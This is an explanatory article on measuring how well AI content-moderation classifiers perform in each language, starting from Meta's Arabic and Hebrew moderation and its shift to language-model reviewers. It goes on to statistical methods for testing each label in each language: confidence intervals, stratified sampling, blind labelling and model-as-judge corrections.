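In 2022, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility published a review, commissioned by Meta, of the company's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that its systems proactively detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so more Hebrew violations stayed online. The company has since built a Hebrew classifier.

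Appeals would have revealed only part of this problem. Arabic speakers can appeal when their posts are removed, but when a Hebrew post that incites violence stays up, there is no removal to appeal. Comparing only reversed removals could therefore make moderation look better in Hebrew, which had no classifier, than in Arabic.

BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in the Palestinian dialect. They were trained partly on decisions made by people who did not know the dialect well, so they were likely to repeat those people's mistakes.

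Facebook's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time", according to press reports on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. This more likely means that 77% of the deleted posts were harmless (a precision of 23%) than that Facebook deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts (a false positive rate of 77%), although the second is the literal reading. If one post in 1,000 was terrorist content and the system found 90% of it, a false positive rate of just 0.3% would produce a precision of 23%.

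### Language models in place of human reviewers

Meta is now giving language models much of the work that its human reviewers did. In March, Meta (2026) announced AI systems that work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. In early tests, the systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement gives no error rates by language, so it doesn't show how well the systems moderate each one.

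Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only if it consistently outperforms existing methods. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, write that the systems could reduce wrongful removals and reviewers' exposure to disturbing material if they live up to Meta's goals.

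The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, reports that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. It had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so BSR's concern about inherited mistakes may also apply to them.

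Meta defends the change by saying that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. The statement appears in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article about interviews that Meta employees gave to The Guardian in November 2026.

The employees described a "mess" and said the systems have trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that break no rules. Some of the remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Another insider, quoted by The Decoder, said the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that oversight is too weak for such a fast rollout.

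Both accounts could be true. Suppose, hypothetically, that human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language, and that language models reduce this to 8% in the languages that account for 90% of decisions but raise it to 15% in the rest. The overall error rate falls to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, a 13% reduction, even though speakers of the less common languages face 50% more mistakes. Meta may well have improved moderation in every language. It could settle the question by publishing the comparison for each language and policy, with the number of decisions behind each figure.

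The employees' accounts are also limited, because they come from a few anonymous people, some of whom may fear for their jobs, and include no error counts. Complaint records may not resolve the disagreement either. If it has become harder to reach someone who can correct a mistake, as the employees say, reversals could fall while wrongful removals rise.

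## How to test each label in each language before deployment

Platforms rarely publish the error rates needed to judge a classifier in a given language. Before deploying a classifier, a team can measure these rates on a sample of its own texts. Suppose a messaging service wants a prompted classifier to assign 20 labels, including "spam" and "threat", in ten languages. That makes 200 cells, one for each label in each language.

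### Setting the requirements

The team should first write down which texts the classifier will read and whether each text counts once or once per view. Dobi and colleagues count views at Pinterest, so an error on a popular post matters more than one on a post few people see.

The next step is to compare the harm of the two errors. Hiding flagged messages automatically does more good than harm only if

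precision > harm of a wrongful removal / (harm of a wrongful removal + benefit of a correct one)

If a wrongful removal does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, precision has to exceed 20% for removals to do more good than harm. If it does nine times as much harm, as deleting a genuine invoice as spam might, precision has to exceed 90%.

If people review flagged messages before the team acts on them, low precision mainly takes up reviewers' time, since they read 1 / precision messages for each true case. But reviewers don't see the threats that the classifier fails to flag, so the team also needs a minimum recall. It should choose all these limits before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to adjust them to fit.

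### Drawing text from the real source

The test texts should be messages that people actually wrote in each language on that service, preferably over several weeks. Samples of equal size for each language are a better starting point than samples in proportion to each language's share of the messages. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a guide for linguists, divides a collection by decade and genre and samples each part in proportion to its size. This works for overall accuracy but would leave too few texts in small languages. If the expected accuracy is 95%, the guide's target of plus or minus one percentage point takes about 1,825 texts, and a language with 1% of the messages would get 18 of them.

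Searching for threats with a classifier, instead of sampling texts at random, is a good way to collect examples for a prompt or for training. Rahman and colleagues tried active learning, in which a classifier repeatedly picks the next texts for people to label, and found about 80% of the hateful tweets in their dataset for half the labelling cost. Threats found this way can't be used to measure recall, because they are the ones a classifier already tends to recognise.

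### How many texts are enough

If a classifier finds 3 of 10 threats, its measured recall is 30%, but another ten threats could easily give a very different figure. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several such methods in simulations. The textbook one, called the Wald interval, did badly with fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, sometimes capturing the true value in 60% of samples or fewer. The Wilson interval was much more reliable. For recall, with n true cases, its two ends are

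[found + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(found × missed / n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

For 3 of 10 threats, this gives (4.92 ± 3.43) / 13.84, or about 11% to 60%. The table shows how the interval narrows for a measured recall of 80%. The last column uses the average share of hateful tweets in HateDay.

| True cases in the sample | Found | 95% interval for recall | Random texts needed at 10% prevalence | Random texts needed at 0.7% prevalence |
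|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 100 | 1,430 |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% | 300 | 4,290 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 1,000 | 14,300 |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% | 3,000 | 42,900 |

The same formula works for precision, with the flagged texts in place of the true cases. F1 combines two rates, so it has no such formula. Anglin recommends adding one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix, drawing thousands of random samples from the result, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of their F1 scores.

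All of these intervals are too narrow if a few people wrote many of the texts, because a classifier that misunderstands someone once will probably do so again. The effective number of cases is about

n / [1 + (texts per author − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between authors. With 30 threats from each of ten authors and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 threats are worth only about 77 independent ones. The simplest precaution is to take one message per author.

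One sample per language can test all 20 labels, so the messaging service doesn't need a separate sample for each of the 200 combinations of label and language. To get 100 cases of a label at 0.7% prevalence, it needs about 14,300 texts per language, or 143,000 across its 10 languages. If three people each read every text at 100 texts an hour, the work takes 429 person-hours per language.

### Estimating recall from fewer labels

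The classifier's own decisions can reduce the reading. Wei and colleagues estimate recall by *stratified sampling*, which weights the results from each group of texts by the group's size, as in the Pinterest example:

recall = (flagged texts × precision) / (flagged texts × precision + unflagged texts × share that are missed cases)

Suppose the classifier reads 100,000 messages and flags 1,000 as threats. People check random samples from both groups.

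| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Checked by people | 200 | 1,000 |
| Threats among those checked | 120 | 2 |
| Estimated threats in the group | 600 | 198 |

Precision is 60%, and estimated recall is 600 / (600 + 198), or 75%. Estimating the false positive rate takes almost no extra work. About 400 of the roughly 99,200 harmless messages were flagged, so the rate is 0.4%.

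The estimate of recall is much less certain than the estimate of precision because it depends on only two missed threats. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for 2 threats in 1,000 unflagged messages is 0.02% to 0.72%, which implies 24 to 713 missed threats and a recall of 96% to 46%. The Wilson interval gives a recall of 92% to 45%. Uncertainty about precision alone would move recall only between 73% and 77%, so extra labelling should go to the unflagged messages. If people checked 10,000 of them and found 20 threats, the range for recall would narrow to about 66% to 83%.

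A cheaper option is to divide the unflagged messages again, by how suspicious they look. The best number to check in each group is proportional to

size of the group × √[share of missed cases × (1 − share of missed cases)]

Suppose 180 of the 198 missed threats are among the 9,000 most suspicious messages and 18 are among the other 90,000. The formula then assigns about the same number of checks to each group. Checking 500 messages from each reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed threats from 140 to 80, about the same reduction as tripling the size of a plain random sample. But a single threat found among the 500 less suspicious messages would still add 180 to the estimate.

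The share of missed cases in each group is unknown, so Wei and colleagues suggest estimating it by labelling a small pilot sample from each group. They sort the texts with a separate fine-tuned model, so the method also works when a prompted classifier returns only a label. If the sorting model performs poorly in Swahili, the method saves less labelling there, but the result isn't biased, because people still decide what counts as a threat.

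Wei and colleagues simulated stratified sampling on news comments, using a filter of ten keywords that was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar benefit for finding paragraphs about wages. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score ranges reduced the spread of repeated recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

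In a test on six Reddit communities, Wei and colleagues estimated that stratified sampling would save 15% to 42% of the labels, but their confidence intervals look far too narrow. In r/legaladvice, a forum for legal questions, they found six personal attacks among 400 visible comments, or 1.5%, and reported an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. The exact interval for 6 of 400 is about 0.6% to 3.2%. By their own calculation, an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 5,000 labels. Even if every removal was correct, the moderators' recall there could be anywhere from about 70% to 93%, rather than the published 81% to 86%.

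### Labelling by fluent speakers

A single labelling mistake can change the result. If one of the two "missed threats" above was really a joke, estimated recall rises from 75% to 86%. If the classifier missed a third threat that the labellers also overlooked, it falls to 67%.

The labellers should be fluent in the language as people use it on the service, including its slang and dialects. They should also work *blind*, judging each message without seeing the classifier's answer. Mixing flagged and unflagged messages in one queue keeps labellers from guessing that answer. At least two people should read each message, and a third should settle disagreements. Rechecking only the apparent misses would bias the test, because it can remove messages wrongly labelled as threats but can't add threats the labellers overlooked. Some of the messages labelled harmless should therefore be rechecked too.

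In *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three people per language or country practised labelling 100 posts at a time until their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, reached 0.7. The practice posts came from older hate speech datasets, where hate is far more common than on Twitter, so agreement on ordinary tweets may have been lower. A team should measure agreement again on the real sample, separately for each language and, where there are enough cases, for each label.

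*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary reviewers' labels with one another and with expert labels on a set of posts. Low agreement among reviewers suggests that the written policy is unclear or their training has failed. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding. In a small language, a team may have no separate experts, so reviewers who share a misunderstanding will look reliable.

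### Freezing the classifier

Before testing, the team should freeze the whole system: the model version, the prompt and its examples, the order of the labels, the temperature, the thresholds, and the software that reads the answers and handles invalid ones. Until then, the team can adjust any of these on separate development texts.

A prompt chosen for its score on the test texts looks better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true recall of 70%, and the team tries each on the same 40 threats. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 83% on average by luck alone. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller but would not disappear. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues use the expert-labelled posts as a fixed set for improving prompts. This is convenient for development, but the final figures should come from texts that nobody used to choose the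 prompt.

Teams should also fix the sample size in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. A team that keeps labelling until the result looks good enough will pass too many bad classifiers.

### Reporting every cell

Listing results for each label can reveal where a classifier is weak. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories, with precision ranging from 93% on the best category to 13% on the worst, a narrow class of attacks on the databases that some AI systems search. The classifier confused these attacks with training data poisoning.

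The table below shows a possible report, with invented figures, for five of the messaging service's 200 cells. People labelled 15,000 random messages in each language, and an invalid answer to a true case counts as a miss. Intervals are in brackets.

| Cell | True cases found | Recall | Flagged messages that are correct | Precision | False positive rate | Invalid answers to true cases | Decision |
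|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, English | 1,350 of 1,500 | 90% (88–91) | 1,350 of 1,440 | 94% (92–95) | 0.7% (0.5–0.8) | 0 | Hide automatically |
| Spam, Swahili | 630 of 900 | 70% (67–73) | 630 of 840 | 75% (72–78) | 1.5% (1.3–1.7) | 6 | Human review |
| Threat, English | 80 of 100 | 80% (71–87) | 80 of 200 | 40% (33–47) | 0.8% (0.7–1.0) | 3 | Human review |
| Threat, Swahili | 20 of 40 | 50% (35–65) | 20 of 80 | 25% (17–35) | 0.4% (0.3–0.5) | 9 | Withhold |
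| Threat, Yoruba | 8 of 10 | 80% (49–94) | 8 of 20 | 40% (22–61) | 0.08% (0.05–0.14) | 0 | Withhold and label more |

The classifier has the same measured recall for threats in English and Yoruba, but the Yoruba figure comes from only ten threats, so the classifier could be missing half of all Yoruba threats. In Swahili, it gave invalid answers for 9 of the 20 threats it missed. If it refused to label those 9, changing the prompt or forcing it to choose a label from the list might recover some.

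A full report would also give the labellers' agreement in each cell. For languages where the team used stratified sampling, it should list the number of texts people read and the weighted estimates, so that readers don't mistake an estimate of 198 missed threats for a count.

### Deploying, reviewing or withholding

The decisions in the table follow a rule the team chose in advance. The service hides messages automatically if the lower end of the interval is at least 80% for precision and 60% for recall. If only recall meets its limit, people review the flagged messages. Otherwise, the service doesn't use the classifier for that cell and keeps its current process. These limits are arbitrary, and a real team should base them on the harm each kind of error causes.

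Judging a cell by the lower end of the interval requires evidence that the classifier performs well enough, so a cell can fail simply because the sample was too small. For threats in Yoruba, the team should fix the size of a second sample before drawing it, then judge the cell on that sample alone.

Withholding a classifier can sometimes be the riskier choice, however. If nobody currently looks for threats in Swahili, reviewers who check 80 flagged messages would find 20 threats that the service would otherwise miss. The service still shouldn't treat Swahili as covered, because it needs another way to find the remaining threats, such as user reports.

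The classifier can also handle the clear texts in a cell while people handle the rest. Ali and colleagues tested a rule for this on 5,000 of their orthopaedic notes. It sent a note to a person if the classifier had low confidence, if the symptoms in the note did not support the predicted category, or if the language looked risky. The rule accepted 72.3% of the classifier's answers, and 84.4% of those were correct, compared with 71.5% of all answers. These figures imply that only about 38% of the answers it set aside were correct, so it was sending the right notes for review. But 15.6% of the accepted answers were still wrong, and the pooled figures could hide a language or category in which the rule accepts far too many wrong answers.

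### Two hundred cells

Spam is common enough that a few thousand messages give a precise result, but rare labels need many more, and the harm from errors varies widely among them. A team that can't test all 200 label-language cells properly can rank them by how much harm an undetected failure would do, spend most of the labelling on threats and similar labels, and leave the rarest low-harm labels switched off or merge them into broader ones.

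Testing many cells also produces some false passes. With 200 separate 95% intervals, about ten will miss the true value, and about five of those will be too favourable to the classifier. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by dividing the permitted 5% error among the cells. For 200 cells, the multiplier in the interval rises from 1.96 to 3.66, and keeping the interval equally narrow takes about 3.5 times as many cases. If the team corrects only for the ten "threat" cells, the multiplier is 2.81 and the team needs about twice as many cases.

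This is another reason to rank the cells first. A strict correction makes sense where one false pass could get someone hurt. For mild rudeness in ten languages, the team can use ordinary intervals, accept that one or two cells may pass by luck, and catch them in later checks. Some of the lowest scores will also be partly due to bad luck, so a second sample is worth drawing before giving up on the classifier in those cells.

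### Using a second model as the labeller

Using another model is the cheapest way to get more labels. At Pinterest, model labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. But the second model's mistakes can make the classifier look much better than it is. Suppose there are 100 threats and the classifier finds 60 of them. If the second model correctly labels 70, including all 60 that the classifier found, measured recall is 60/70, or 86%, when true recall is 60%. If it instead correctly labelled 70% of the threats in each group, it would confirm 42 of the 60 and find 28 of the 40 misses, and measured recall would be 42/70, the correct 60%. Models trained on similar text may well miss the same threats, especially in a language they both handle poorly.

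The prompt given to the second model, the judge, also affects the measured accuracy. Skewed "yes" examples tested by Ahmad and colleagues inflated another model's measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one dataset and 15.6 on the other. Even with balanced examples, the judge's individual decisions were unreliable.

A team can correct the second model's totals with the prevalence formula given earlier, using the model's recall and false positive rate on human-labelled texts. Dobi and colleagues say that Pinterest monitors these rates but reports the uncorrected prevalence unless false positives, or the gap between model and human labels, become large enough to matter. The rates used in the correction need to come from the same language as the texts being counted. Suppose 1% of messages are threats and the second model has a recall of 90% in both English and Swahili, but a false positive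 rate of 0.1% in English and 1% in Swahili. Correcting the Swahili figures with the English rates would give a prevalence of 2%, twice the true value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) identifies this kind of difference in error rates as a source of bias in tests that use models as judges.

Measuring the second model's errors can also take more human labels than using that model saves. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on two sets of exam-style questions, then compared how many human labels they would need with and without a judge. The judge reduced the number in only 6 of 56 pairings on one set and in none on the other. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. Most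 of the answers were correct, so a judge could be right most of the time while accepting many wrong ones.

For a rare label, whether using a second model as a judge reduces human labelling depends on the model's false positive rate. By Choi and colleagues' formula, estimating a prevalence of 1% with a judge that has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate takes about 30% more human labels than direct labelling. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, it takes about a seventh as many as direct labelling. The formula assumes that someone can supply known threats on which to test the judge, and finding those is usually the hardest part.

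### Combining human and model labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a few human labels to correct a large number of model labels:

estimated share = model's share over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the texts people checked

Suppose a second model marks 0.5% of the 99,000 unflagged messages as threats. In a random sample of 1,000 of these messages, the model marks seven as threats and people mark three. The estimated share of threats among the unflagged messages is 0.5% + (0.3% − 0.7%) = 0.1%, while the human labels alone would give 0.3%. The estimate is lower because it corrects for the sample containing a larger share of messages marked by the model than the full set does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with a random sample, the estimate is correct on average however bad the model is.

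But a bad model can make the estimate less precise. When there are plenty of model labels, the plain version helps with a rare label only if the texts on which people and the model disagree are fewer than the texts that truly have the label. This again requires the model's precision to exceed about 50%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by an adjustable weight, so the team can rely less on a weak model. At the best weight, and with unlimited model labels, the share of human labels saved equals the square of the correlation between the human and model labels.

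For yes-or-no labels, that correlation is the MCC. In the earlier two-language example, MCC was 0.65 in language A and 0.26 in language B. A labelling model with those MCCs would save about 42% of the human labels in A and 7% in B, so it would help least where the classifier most needs testing. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that the weighted method gave only a marginal improvement on real data, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

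Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judging model is no more accurate than the model it tests, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller.

*Design-based supervised learning* is a related method for using the labels in a later analysis, such as testing whether threats become more common before elections. For each text that people checked, it subtracts the model's label from the human label, divides the result by the text's chance of being selected for checking, and adds that to the model's label. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 classification tasks and found little bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The method assumes that the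 human labels are correct and that all the texts are available from the start, so it suits an archive better than a live feed.

These methods are worth using where the second model has been shown to perform well. They reduce the amount of human labelling needed in each language, but some is still necessary.

### Borrowing strength from other languages

A *hierarchical model* estimates all the languages together and pulls each result towards the average, more strongly for languages with less data. In a simple version, the average counts as a fixed number of extra cases. Suppose average recall is 80% and counts as 20 extra threats, 16 of which were found. A language where the classifier found 3 of 10 threats then gets an estimate of (3 + 16) / (10 + 20), or 63%. If it had found 30 of 100, the estimate would be 38%.

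Estimates like these are usually closer to the truth on average over many languages. But the method assumes that an untested language probably resembles the others, which is what the test should check. If a language has little data and its true recall is low, the estimate will be too high. Hierarchical estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to label more data, but they are a poor basis for approving a rare label in a low-resource language.

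*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets. Each task was a yes-or-no prediction from a table of data, such as whether a patient has diabetes. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between tasks on the same dataset, and the rest was between datasets. These tasks are not text classification, but the result suggests that a model's success on one label may be a weak predictor of its success on another, even when the texts are the same.

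Ren and colleagues also tried to predict performance without any labelled data. The models' own forecasts of how well they would do were mostly useless, although GPT-4o's had some predictive value. The best simple predictor was how widely a model's probabilities varied from case to case, which explained 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the 31 main tasks and 27% of the variation in a small Llama model's.

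The spread of a model's probabilities would be a very poor guide to its accuracy on rare labels. GPT-4o-mini did much better than average on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. But a perfect classifier for a label with 1% prevalence would give 1 to one text in a hundred and 0 to the rest, for a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Ren and colleagues recommend their measures for screening out unpromising tasks, not as a substitute for labelled tests when the consequences matter.

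### Testing again after a change

The results apply only to the system and texts the team tested. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on the same expert-labelled posts. In one policy area, recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the reviewer's for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4 points above it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's recall was 8 points below the reviewer's in one configuration and 2 points above it in another that included the complete policy document. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can, and tests each new version against expert labels before using it.

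When only the model or prompt changes, the team can run the old and new versions on the same labelled texts, which takes far fewer cases than two separate tests. Suppose the old version found 80 of 100 threats and the new one finds 70. With separate samples of 100, that difference could easily be chance. On the same 100 threats, the new version might miss 12 that the old one found and find only 2 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The old texts gradually become less useful for this comparison, because each round of prompt changes adapts the classifier to them.

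When the messages change, the team needs new labels. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers for this reason. In a small language, such a sample would contain too few threats to measure recall every week, but the team can still track the share of messages flagged and the share of invalid answers in every cell. If the share flagged as threats in Swahili suddenly doubles, people may be making more threats, or the classifier may be misclassifying new slang. Fluent speakers can find out which by reading a fresh sample of the flagged messages. A new kind of threat that the classifier never flags would leave both figures unchanged, so the team also needs to regularly sample new unflagged messages.
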